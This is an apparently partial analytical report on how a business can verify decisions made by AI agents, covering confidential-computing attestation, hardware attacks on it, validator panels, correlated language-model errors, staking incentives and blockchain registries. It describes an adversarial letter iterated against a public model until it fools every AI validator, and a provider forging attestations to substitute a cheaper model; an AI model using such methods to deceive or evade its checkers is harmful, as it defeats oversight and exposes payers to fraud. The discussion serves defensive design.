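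Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput for Llama 2 7B on an H100. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, and they expected the newer chips that do to be slower. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses of 15% for Mistral-7B (from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second) and 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They report these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed. The first token took 22% to 28% longer.

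Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% on NVIDIA's newer B200 with carefully adjusted software, but 30% to 40% with standard software. In one test, a program sent about 181 separate commands to the GPU for each step, and protection made the step take 2.4 times as long. When the program sent the commands as one bundle, the slowdown was 4%. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, though they publish their settings in detail.

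Confidential computing reduces throughput much more when a provider keeps swapping models in and out of the GPU, because the provider has to encrypt the weights every time it loads them. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that throughput for this kind of use was 45% to 70% higher without the protection.

Even these overheads are much smaller than FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, and nobody has to run the model again. The provider can keep using floating-point arithmetic, random sampling and long prompts, and can keep its weights secret. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* adds that developers no longer have to write special software, since protected virtual machines are designed to work much like ordinary ones. Google Cloud already rents these machines with Blackwell GPUs. For a company that needs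 evidence about long agent runs today, attestation is probably the only affordable choice.

### Designs from Google, Anthropic and others

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that processes personal data with Gemini models. The service uses protected areas on AMD processors and a hardened version of Google's own AI chips, TPUs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (June 2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out principles for a similar service. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), one server decrypts each request, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again. The request then goes to a second server that runs the model, where only a small loading program handles the decrypted data and weights. A key server checks this program's measurement before giving it the decryption keys. Anthropic called the design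 a sketch of its research and did not promise a product.

EigenCompute, from the company behind EigenAI, runs customers' programs in protected areas. Marlin's Oyster network does the same on protected machines, which can supply attestations for agents registered under ERC-8004.

### Two authorities that remain

Each of these designs still depends on the hardware maker's root key, the private key at the top of the certificate chain. Anyone who obtained it could certify an ordinary computer as a protected one. NVIDIA also decides which certificates to revoke and which firmware measurements count as correct, so a verifier depends on the company at every stage of the GPU check.

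Hardware makers can be careless as well as dishonest. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD used an insecure hash to check signatures on its processors' low-level code, so an attacker could load malicious code underneath AMD's protection.

The other authority decides which measurement of the provider's software is acceptable. The measurement is a hash, which doesn't show whether a program is any good, and every update produces a new one, so someone has to maintain a list of approved hashes. If that person adds a version that loads a cheaper model, the attestation will be genuine and the bank will accept it. Google checks its servers against internal reference values. In Anthropic's design, the decision "ultimately rests on the keyserver".

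Outsiders could examine only part of Google's system when it launched. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on an audit, but the AMD platform was out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the audit identified three issues in the attestation mechanism. Google publishes hashes of its server programs before running them, and said that a later release would let experts inspect the attestation evidence. *OpenPcc* (2026) nonetheless describes Google's assurances as hard to verify because the code is closed.

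### What a network of validators can add

A validator network can take over the second authority's job. Marlin uses reproducible builds, which always turn the same source code into the same program. Seven validators can each read the public code, build the program and calculate the measurement the hardware should report. If the bank requires five signatures before it accepts a new measurement, neither the provider nor a single key server can substitute a different version. Anthropic is exploring a related arrangement, in which other parties check the code and run independent key servers.

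Marlin also has a smart contract that checks attestations on a blockchain. The full check is expensive there, so the contract can check one protected verifier once and then accept that verifier's signatures on later attestations. However, a fault in the verifier could affect every agent that relies on it.

Validators can't rebuild a program if the provider keeps the source code secret. They may also all miss the same bug. Marlin's certificates end at Amazon's root key, no matter how many validators check them. If someone steals a key that Amazon has certified and uses it to forge a report, seven honest validators will find the signature valid and approve the report. They can't tell from the report whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or in the attacker's house.

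### The physical attacks of autumn 2025

Three attacks published in September and October 2025 showed that this was a practical problem. All of them required physical access to the server. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, one of the three, says that an attacker might get this access through maintenance staff or government surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace.

| Attack | Protection affected | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gains |
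|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Control over the contents of protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | A key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's GPU protection | Under $1,000 | Secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys |

SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* is the source for the costs of Battering RAM and WireTap. Both attacks affected servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, but TEE.fail later worked on newer servers with DDR5. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that they extracted attestation keys from some fully updated machines. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could use such keys to run AI workloads without any protection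 while defeating NVIDIA's attestation. A dishonest provider could then run a cheap model on an ordinary server and still send the bank a report that passes every check.

The need for physical access gives some reassurance to customers of a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. It gives much less reassurance in an open network, where operators keep the machines on their own premises and have unlimited time with them. The WireTap researchers demonstrated their attack on four blockchain networks: Phala, Secret, Crust and IntegriTEE. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers obtained keys for Phala and Secret that could decrypt private contract data across each network.

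In response, Phala (2025) announced on 30 September that it was abandoning SGX for Intel TDX and NVIDIA's GPU protection, but TEE.fail affected both weeks later. Phala also said that its network was unaffected because a restricted group of "gatekeepers" held the master key. Restricting the key this way may well be effective, but it requires trusting whoever chooses the gatekeepers.

Secret Network said that it had added countermeasures in a recent upgrade and that data and funds were safe. It gave a similar assurance after TEE.fail.

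KU Leuven's researchers say the weakness behind Battering RAM lies in the hardware design, so it can't easily be fixed. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 had already listed sophisticated physical attacks as outside the chip's protection. Chip makers can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only if they find out about the theft.

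### Combining makers and methods

A server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU already involves two makers. *C8s* (2026) describes a system that checks evidence from both, using the processor as the trust anchor for the GPU. Checking both doesn't give the bank a second line of defence, because a failure in either part can produce a false reply.

The second maker's hardware helps only if it does the work separately. The company could send the invoice to two complete machines and pay only if both approve. It could also pair one protected machine with a validator that runs the model again.

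| Design | A false "pay" gets through if | The invoice leaks if |
|---|---|---|
| One machine with parts from two makers | Either part's protection fails | Either part's protection fails |
| Two separate machines, with no maker in common | Both machines' protection fails | Either machine's protection fails |
| One machine, and a validator re-runs every decision | The machine's protection fails and the validator is dishonest or mistaken | The machine's protection fails or the validator reveals it |

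Suppose each machine's protection has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other. The chance that both fail is then 0.01%, but the chance that at least one fails and exposes the invoice is almost 2%. Adding the second machine therefore makes the decision safer but the data less private.

It is hard to make the machines independent of each other. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, so requiring one machine from each would not have stopped an attacker with access to both. If both machines use NVIDIA GPUs, they also depend on the same NVIDIA root key. A machine with Google's TPUs would have less in common with them, but the provider would have to run the same model on very different hardware. Rounding differences could then make two machines give different answers about a borderline invoice even if neither had been tampered with, and a person would have to decide.

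A validator can re-run the model without depending on a second hardware maker's key, but it needs the invoice and the weights. Marlin suggests that validators could re-execute agents' tasks inside their own protected machines, which would keep this data from the validators' operators. But if the provider and validator both use Amazon's hardware, the same stolen key could defeat both checks.

The validator could save money by re-running only a random sample of decisions, but a spot check would probably miss a report forged for a single payment. For a $50,000 invoice, the bank should always wait for the re-run.

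## Choosing validators and counting their votes

A bank that waits for one validator to re-run the $50,000 decision still depends on that validator's honesty and skill. A panel spreads the risk, but the bank then has to decide how to choose the members and how many must agree. A panel can approve a bad payment because its members lie or make mistakes, or because one company secretly controls most of them.

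### Why five signatures out of seven

A network usually needs at least 3*f* + 1 validators to tolerate *f* faulty ones. Signing the votes lowers this threshold only if messages are sure to arrive within a known time, which nobody can guarantee on the internet. Without that guarantee, the other validators can't tell whether one that hasn't replied has a slow connection or has stopped.

Suppose up to two of seven validators may be faulty. Both may stay silent, so five votes must be enough for a verdict. But the two that didn't reply may be honest, and two of the five that did may be lying. Even then, two conflicting verdicts can't both get five votes, because any two groups of five taken from seven share at least three members. At least one of those three is honest, and an honest validator won't sign both "approved" and "rejected" for the same action.

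With only six validators, two of which may be faulty, four votes would have to be enough. Two groups of four may share just two members, and if both are faulty, the bank could receive four signatures for "approved" while the company receives four for "rejected". In a panel of *n* validators, up to *f* of them faulty, a verdict can rely on at most *n* − *f* votes, and two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members. The shared members must outnumber the faulty ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

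A panel that posts its votes on a shared ledger can work with fewer members. Everyone sees the same votes in the same order, so a validator can't give the bank and the company different answers. The bank counts the votes after a deadline, and a majority is enough, since four honest validators outvote three hostile ones. All four honest votes must arrive before the deadline, though, and the computers that maintain the ledger need their own protection against Byzantine faults to agree on the order of the votes.

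The bank can also ask for more than a majority. This makes a bad payment harder to approve but a good one easier to block:

| Signatures required out of seven | Hostile validators needed to approve a bad payment | Hostile validators needed to block a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

Five seems a reasonable compromise for a large invoice.

### Drawing the committee by lot

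If the same seven validators check every invoice, a fraudulent supplier knows whom to corrupt. The bank can instead draw a new committee at random from a large pool for each invoice. The supplier then has to corrupt much of the pool or get lucky in the draw.

If a share *p* of the pool is hostile, the chance of exactly *k* hostile members in a committee of *n* is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from *n*. For a committee of seven from a pool that is 20% hostile, the chance of exactly four is 35 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8³, or about 2.9%. Adding the chances of five, six and seven gives a 3.3% chance of at least four.

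| Hostile share of the pool | Hostile majority in a committee of 7 | Hostile majority in a committee of 21 | At least 5 hostile members out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 29% | 17% | 9.6% |

If 20% of the validators in a pool are hostile, a company that pays 300 invoices a week and uses committees of seven would send about ten invoices a week to a committee with a hostile majority. Committees of 21 would reduce that to about one every three and a half weeks, but the company would pay for three times as many checks. Larger committees help much less when 40% of the pool is hostile. The company would then need committees of about 235 to reduce the risk of a hostile majority to 0.1%, so it would do better to keep hostile validators out of the pool.

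Requiring five signatures out of seven reduces the risk of approving a bad payment, but it would also let three hostile members block a good one. Hostile members would hold at least three seats in 15% of committees drawn from a pool that is 20% hostile, and in 58% of committees drawn from a pool that is 40% hostile.

These figures assume that the draw is fair and that the supplier gets only one draw. If each draw has a 3.3% chance of producing a hostile majority, a supplier who can resubmit a rejected invoice has a better than even chance of getting one within 21 attempts. If the draw depends only on a hash of the invoice, the supplier can change a comma and test the new result in private. The random number should therefore come from a source nobody can predict until the supplier has submitted the invoice, and a rejected invoice should go back to the same committee.

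### Honest mistakes

The same arithmetic applies to validators that are honest but sometimes wrong. If seven independent validators are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 96.7% of the time. With 21 validators, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785. A larger jury is more reliable if every member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent.

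The theorem also implies that adding validators makes a panel less accurate when each validator is right less than half the time. If each validator recognises a subtle new kind of fraud only 40% of the time, a majority vote of seven validators will be right in 29% of cases, and a majority vote of 21 in only 17%.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose that in half of all cases a common cause makes all seven validators right or wrong together. In those cases the panel is right 80% of the time, the same as a single validator. In the other half it is still right 96.7% of the time. Overall it is right about 88% of the time, so it makes more than three times as many mistakes as a panel of independent validators. Adding members can't raise its accuracy above 90%, because the common cause alone produces an error in one case out of ten.

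A bank might therefore do better with slightly less accurate validators whose errors are independent. If seven such validators are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right about 93% of the time.

### Language models make the same mistakes

AI validators on the same panel are unlikely to make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

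Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. A bank could respond by mixing suppliers, but Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even across different companies and architectures. In one odd case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no relationship between them is publicly known. So a bank that picks the best model from each of seven companies may get less variety than it expects.

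Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate job applicants, then simulated employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers decided independently, all of them would reject only about 0.3% of applicants, but in the simulation they all rejected around 20%. The employers resemble a validator panel that relies on at least one careful member to object, and the extra employers helped much less than their number suggests.

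An invoice check has only two answers, "pay" or "refuse", so two validators that are both wrong about an invoice must have given the same answer, unlike in a multiple-choice test. It matters more whether they are wrong about the same invoices. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures something closer to this. It compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation would appear even among perfect forecasters, because nobody can foresee some events, but a vote still cannot correct an error that all the validators share.

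A standard statistical formula gives a rough idea of how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra validators. If the errors of *n* validators have a correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates reduces random error only as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. Seven validators with a correlation of 0.75 are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. The formula applies to averages rather than majority votes, and errors in checking invoices may be correlated differently from errors in forecasting, but seven votes from leading models could easily be worth fewer than two independent votes.

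### One letter, seven deceived validators

Suppose a supplier charges twice for the same chairs and encloses a letter claiming that the first invoice was cancelled. Seven validators built on the same model process this letter with the same weights. Random sampling may vary the wording of their replies, but it often leaves the conclusion unchanged. Assigning them different roles, such as compliance officer and cost optimiser, changes their instructions but does not remove any blind spot in the model.

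If the panel uses a public model, the supplier can also test the letter on its own copy beforehand and rewrite it until the copy reliably accepts it. The same letter will then probably deceive all seven validators.

Using several models makes the validators harder to fool, although text written to fool one model sometimes fools others. Giving each validator different evidence would help more. One could read the letter while another looks for the cancellation in the bank's records and a third asks the warehouse how many deliveries it received. The oracle problem remains, because somebody has to provide those records, but the supplier would have to corrupt more than one of them.

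### TRUST: programs, models and people

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper published in April, proposes a network that would divide this work among different kinds of checker and examine a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In its example, two models calculate a stroke-risk score for a 58-year-old patient. Both get the correct value of 2, so a check of the score alone would pass both, but only one applies all the rules properly. The other confuses the patient's age with his weight, skips a rule, and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test instead of reading it in the notes.

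The network would handle the invoice as follows:

1. The AI provider submits the model's reasoning trace, the written steps that led to its answer. Software splits it into segments at five levels: goal, strategy, tactic, step and operation. "Decide whether to pay" is a goal, while "200 chairs at $250 come to $50,000" is an operation.
2. The software sends each segment to a suitable tier of checkers, which Huang and colleagues call auditors.
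3. For each segment, the network draws a committee at random. An auditor's chance of selection depends on its stake. The draw uses a verifiable random function, which gives a random-looking result with a proof that nobody tampered with it.
4. Each auditor decides "pass" or "fail" and publishes a commitment to its vote, with a secret random number to hide it.
5. When the deadline for commitments has passed, the auditors reveal their votes and random numbers, and a smart contract checks them against the commitments. An auditor that doesn't reveal its vote loses its stake for that round.
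6. A segment passes if auditors with at least 66% of the committee's stake approve it. The whole trace passes if enough segments do, including every segment on the path from the goal to the final answer.

The commit-reveal procedure in steps 4 and 5 stops lazy auditors from copying votes they can see, but it can't stop auditors from agreeing on a vote in a private chat beforehand.

| Tier | What it checks | Assumed error rate | Assumed hostile share | Cost of a check | Share of the work |
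|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Arithmetic, code, data formats | 0% | 0% | $0.001 to $0.01 | 60% to 70% |
| Language models | Ordinary reasoning steps | About 5% | 0% | $0.01 to $0.10 | 25% to 35% |
| Human experts | Ambiguous or high-stakes steps, appeals | About 30% | Up to 10% | $1 to $10 | 5% to 10% |

An audit without people takes about 7.5 seconds, while human experts can take minutes or hours. Sending arithmetic to a program makes sense because the program can determine the answer, and a vote can't improve on it.

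Each auditor sees only its own segment and the ones that segment directly depends on, which protects the provider's secrets. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may miss errors spread over several segments. The double charge could be such an error if one auditor sees that the new invoice matches the delivery note and another sees that the company paid the earlier invoice, since neither may have a reason to object.

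#### What the tests and guarantees cover

Huang and colleagues report 72.4% accuracy and resilience when 20% of the network is corrupt. They say the accuracy is 4 to 18% higher than that of other methods, but don't specify whether they mean per cent or percentage points. The white paper doesn't describe the experiments behind these results, so a reader can't tell what counted as correct or how the corrupt auditors behaved. At 72.4% accuracy, more than one verdict in four is wrong, which is too many for a bank to pay $50,000 on the verdict alone.

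A test closer to the purchasing example used agents on tasks from two benchmarks, WebArena and AgentBench. Requiring approval for sensitive actions reduced harmful actions from 8.2% to 0.4% and raised the success rate from 67.3% to 71.8%. However, the sample contract for such approvals approves a sensitive action if the caller lists at least two approvers, without checking that they are different or that they signed anything. The code is only an illustration, but a live system with this flaw would let an agent approve its own payments.

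The abstract also claims that the voting guarantees correct results with 30% hostile participation. This covers only hostile people, because the analysis assumes that no program or language model is hostile. The human tier alone also can't meet the conditions for the guarantee. If 30% of the experts are hostile and the others are wrong 30% of the time, each seat's vote has only a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of being correct. Because this is below 50%, the jury theorem implies that a larger committee would be less accurate. The trace as a whole could still reach its threshold because programs check most segments, but people check the segments that need judgement.

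Huang and colleagues miscalculate even the milder example in their white paper. For five human auditors, with a 10% hostile rate, a 30% honest error rate and four correct votes required, they report that a sound segment passes 84.7% of the time, but their formula gives about 39%. Each auditor votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the chance of at least four correct votes is 5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵. If the path to the final answer included three such segments, a sound trace would pass only about 6% of the time.

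The formula also gives every seat equal weight, whereas votes are weighted by stake. If one auditor on a committee has staked 1,000 tokens and the other four have staked 100 each, the first has 71% of the stake and can pass any segment alone. Huang and colleagues mention limits on stakes, which would be essential here.

#### The profitability theorem

Huang and colleagues prove a theorem about both safety and money. The safety part puts an upper limit on the chance that a sound trace fails its audit. The theorem doesn't cover the chance that a bad trace passes, which is the more expensive mistake for the bank.

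The other part gives conditions under which honest auditors expect to profit and hostile ones to lose. In the worked example, a correct vote earns 6 tokens, and an incorrect vote costs 8 if the network slashes the auditor. The probability of slashing depends on the auditor's reputation and can be up to 50%. An honest auditor that is wrong 30% of the time therefore earns at least 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 tokens a segment on average. An auditor that has a poor reputation and always votes incorrectly loses an average of 4 tokens a segment. The white paper first sets the minimum probability of slashing at 20%, but this violates one of the theorem's conditions, so it raises the minimum to 35%.

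Huang and colleagues calculate that, over a day with 1,440 segments, an honest auditor has less than a 10⁻⁸⁸ chance of failing to profit, and a hostile one has less than a 10⁻²⁷ chance of breaking even. In their theorem, a vote is correct if it agrees with the consensus, so if hostile auditors have enough votes to decide the outcome, they collect the rewards and honest dissenters pay the penalties. The theorem also does not cover bribes or auditors that vote without checking.

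The tiny probabilities depend on errors being independent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, since several language models may make similar mistakes. They suggest using different model families, adding correlation to the formula, or using inequalities for weakly dependent errors, but they don't work out any of these. Measurements by Kim and colleagues suggest that using different families would help only partly, and that good models' errors are more than weakly dependent. If one misconception affects a whole batch of segments, an honest auditor could be wrong about hundreds of them on the same day.

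### A public register of verdicts

The bank also needs to find validators and record their answers. The ERC-8004 standard includes a Validation Registry for this. In Ethereum's text of the standard, the owner or operator of an agent names one validator by its blockchain address and posts a link to the evidence, along with a hash of that evidence. Only the validator at that address can answer, by giving a number from 0 (failed) to 100 (passed) and an optional link to a report.

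The agent's owner chooses who checks the agent, much as a company chooses its auditor. The registry can show an average score, which the owner could easily raise by choosing friendly validators unless the average is limited to trusted ones. If one strict validator gives 0 and nine friendly ones give 100, the average is 90. A validator can also change its answer later, so the bank should read the history as well as the latest score. The standard does not cover rewards or penalties.

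QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026) points out two further gaps. A request has no time limit, so it stays open forever if the validator never responds. The contract also confirms only that the answer came from the named address, so it can't detect whether the validator was paid to give a score of 100.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an early draft of the standard, allowed the named address to belong to a single trusted agent or to a committee in which a set number of members must agree. It left the committee's rules to whoever built the committee.

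#### What people have actually used

Almost nobody seems to have used the Validation Registry in the first half of 2026. In April, *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left the registry out because it did not yet hold meaningful data. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which covers Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base until 13 May, found no confirmed deployment on the main networks. The standard's validators therefore have no real track record for a bank to examine.

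The registers of agents and feedback were used more, and they suggest what might happen to a validator register that anyone can join. By 13 May the three networks had more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and a service that responded. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the agents.

The same analysis classified 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the network, as coordinated fake identities. Without their feedback, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no valid reviews left. Building or ruining a reputation cost a median of less than six cents. A bank that drew a committee from such a register could not tell whether 20% or 80% of the pool was hostile.

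OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined about 34,000 agents on Ethereum up to 9 June. About 95% had no recorded clients, and agents rarely rated one another. OB-David cautions that much of the agents' work happens off the blockchain and that high fees may push activity to other networks. The figures may therefore understate how much agents do, but they are not evidence that a working market for independent checks had emerged.

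### Counting operators

*ERC-8294* is a draft extension that would give validator networks a common interface. A client could, for example, ask for seven validators from at least five operators and require five replies within ten minutes. A network that couldn't meet those terms would have to refuse the job. Each validator would sign its verdict, and an aggregator would collect them and send the result to the ERC-8004 registry.

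Pocket Network Foundation (2026) announced the proposal on 23 June, when it was awaiting review by Ethereum's editors. The foundation led the work and runs a network that could sell such checks.

One operator can still dominate the vote if the client sets the minimum number of operators too low. With seven validators from three operators, one operator could hold five seats. If the client requires five operators, each must have at least one seat, so none can hold more than three, which is too few to decide a majority vote alone.

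Under the draft, clients also can't tell whether the aggregator left out a vote, because the signed bundle proves only which answers it included. Suppose four validators reply "refuse" and three reply "pay". If five replies are enough, the aggregator can drop two refusals and report a majority of three to two for paying. In the *ERC-8294* discussion, one contributor wants the standard to require the complete set of verdicts, so that clients can recount them. Validators could also publish their answers separately. A simpler protection is to require four approvals out of the seven seats instead of a majority of the replies. Dropping refusals would then no longer help a payment pass, although the aggregator could still block one by hiding approvals.

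A contract can count operators but can't prove that they are independent, as the Foundation concedes. One firm could register five companies, give each its own blockchain address and appear as five operators. The draft would require each network to publish how it identifies operators and how concentrated they are, and the client would have to decide whether to believe that information. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's protocol identity, which ERC-8004 provides, from its economic identity, which ERC-8004 doesn't provide.

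### The Ronin theft

In March 2022, thieves stole 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in the digital coin USDC, worth around $600 million in total, from the Ronin bridge. The bridge moved money between Ethereum and the network used by the online game Axie Infinity. It had nine validators, and any five could approve a withdrawal.

Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the nine validators. By its own account, the thieves broke into its systems and gained control of all four. They got the fifth signature from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf while the network was overloaded. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't.

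The bridge worked as designed, since it received five valid signatures. Two operators ran the five validators that the thieves needed, and because of the forgotten permission, breaking into one company was enough to get all five signatures.

If each operator had a 10% chance of a serious break-in, the chance of at least five out of nine separate operators being broken into would be about 0.09%. If one company could provide five signatures, the chance of attackers obtaining five would be at least 10%. Sky Mavis later raised the threshold to eight signatures, which would have forced the thieves to corrupt three more validators.

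A contract that counted operators would probably have listed the DAO separately, and that listing would have been formally accurate. Finding the problem required asking who could produce each signature. The bank should ask this about its own panel, taking into account old permissions, shared administrators and backup copies of keys. It should also ask who owns the operators and who pays them.

The number of independent votes can differ for each kind of failure. Suppose the bank requires signatures from five of seven validators. Seven unrelated companies run the validators, but five of them use the same model on the same cloud service. A thief who wants to steal the companies' keys has to break into five companies, though breaking into the shared cloud service may be enough. A supplier may be able to get the five signatures without any break-in, by sending a letter that misleads the shared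 model.

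## Making honest checking pay, and collusion costly

Seven validators with different owners and different models could still approve the double charge. The supplier might bribe them, or they might sign without looking because a proper check costs money. Most networks rely on deposits, penalties and rewards to prevent this, so a bank that uses such a network needs to know whether the amounts are large enough.

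### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose somebody at the AI provider is working with the supplier and can make the model's answer read "pay". Call the gain from cheating *g* and the chance that a check catches it *q*. If a check catches it, the cheat gains nothing and the provider loses its stake, *S*. On average, cheating gains (1 − *q*)*g* and costs *qS*, so it doesn't pay as long as

*qS* > (1 − *q*)*g*

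For a $50,000 invoice and random checks on 5% of cases, *S* must exceed $50,000 × 0.95 / 0.05 = $950,000.

| Share of cases checked | Deposit needed against a $50,000 fraud | Deposit needed against a $1 saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $950,000 | $19 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $4 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $1 |
| 99% | $505 | 1 cent |

Deposits therefore work much better against a provider that saves a dollar per request by using a cheaper model than against one large fraud. If re-running a decision costs a few dollars, checking every large invoice is cheaper than finding a provider willing to lock up $950,000.

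The calculation also assumes that a check always detects a false answer. If it detects only half of them, *q* falls to 2.5% and the required deposit rises to $1.95 million. Another assumption is that the bank still has the money when the check finishes. If not, the cheat keeps the $50,000 even when caught, so *qS* must exceed *g* and, with *q* at 5%, the deposit must exceed $1 million.

### One deposit behind many invoices

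Few providers would lock up $950,000 for one invoice, so in practice one deposit backs many. Suppose the provider handles 20 invoices of $50,000 before anyone can seize its deposit, and cheats on all of them. On average 19 go undetected, which brings in $950,000. The chance that a check catches at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, but the provider can lose its deposit only once, so the expected penalty is about $609,000. Cheating therefore earns about $341,000 on average. To remove this profit, the deposit would have to be about $1.48 million for 20 invoices and $4.8 million for 100.

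EigenLayer, a system built on Ethereum, supports restaking, which lets validators pledge the same deposit to several services. According to *The Cost of Secure Restaking vs. Proof-of-Stake* (2025), this can reduce the total amount that validators have to lock up. The danger is that validators may attack several services together. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) models an attack as profitable when the net profit from corrupting a group of services exceeds the attackers' total stake. A bank that compares the validators' deposits only with its own $50,000 overlooks everyone else who relies on the same deposits.

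Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) argue in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* that partial penalties gradually weaken deterrence, because each one shrinks the stake that later penalties are based on. Suppose a provider saves $1 per request by running a cheaper model, validators check 1% of requests, and each detected cheat costs 20% of the remaining stake. With a stake of $500, the expected penalty per request is 1% of $100, or $1, which equals the saving. After the first detection the stake is $400 and the expected penalty falls to 80 cents, so continuing to cheat is profitable on average. Taking the whole stake at the first detected offence prevents this.

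Shang and colleagues calculate that the deposit in this example needs to be 3.8% larger if the provider has a 95% chance of staying in the network from one day to the next. They treat 92% to 98% as realistic, but their estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of providers leave each day implies a chance of about 98.5% to 99.5%. At those rates, their formula requires a deposit 13% to 39% larger, instead of 3.8%. They also estimate that a cheating provider could earn 5.4% to 8.2% more than an honest one on EigenAI, and somewhat less on two similar systems, VeriLLM and Sertn. They base these estimates on price differences between models, not on observed cheating.

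### The verifier's dilemma

So far the calculations have assumed that somebody actually checks 5% of cases. Suppose a check costs the validator $2, and catching a false answer earns it $1,000. With a deposit of $950,000, the provider and the validator face these outcomes:

| | Provider is honest | Provider cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Validator checks | Validator loses $2 | Validator gains $998; provider loses $950,000 |
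| Validator skips the check | Nobody gains or loses | Provider gains $50,000 |

Whatever fixed choices the provider and validator make, at least one of them would do better by changing. If the provider never cheats, the validator saves $2 by skipping the check. Once the validator stops checking, the provider gains by cheating, which makes checking profitable again. If the validator then checks every time, the provider does better to stop cheating.

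The only stable outcome is a mixture in which validators check 5% of cases and 0.2% of answers are false. At that checking rate, the provider has no reason to prefer honesty or cheating. Validators are also indifferent between checking and skipping, because the expected reward for a check is 0.2% of $1,000, or $2, which is what the check costs. At 300 invoices a week, there would be a false answer about every 12 days. Doubling the provider's deposit wouldn't change the rate of false answers, because validators would check about half as often. Raising the reward for catching a false answer to $10,000 would reduce the rate to one in 5,000, but no finite reward would bring it to zero.

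Luu and others named this the verifier's dilemma in 2015. They were writing about blockchain miners, who earn money by adding new blocks and lose time when they check other people's (*Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, 2020). Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove a general version in *It Takes Two*. If verifiers can report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs anything, no system of payments has a stable state in which the prover always works honestly and the verifiers always check.

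*Flow* (2019), a blockchain design, points out that adding more verifiers doesn't help, even if none of them is colluding with the party they check. Each can save money by approving the result without doing the work. A fixed fee for every verdict doesn't help either, because a verifier can collect it without checking.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) attributes the Bitcoin fork of 4 July 2015 to this problem. The fork temporarily derailed the whole network.

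### Planted errors

In Truebit, Teutsch and Reitwießner's system for buying computation through Ethereum, the provider has to submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks. This gives validators errors to find, and a validator that reports one wins a jackpot.

1. The provider commits to a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one by publishing a hash of each.
2. The hash of the next block on the blockchain, combined with a secret number that the provider committed to earlier, determines which answer it must submit. Nobody can predict the result beforehand, and the validators still don't know it when they check.
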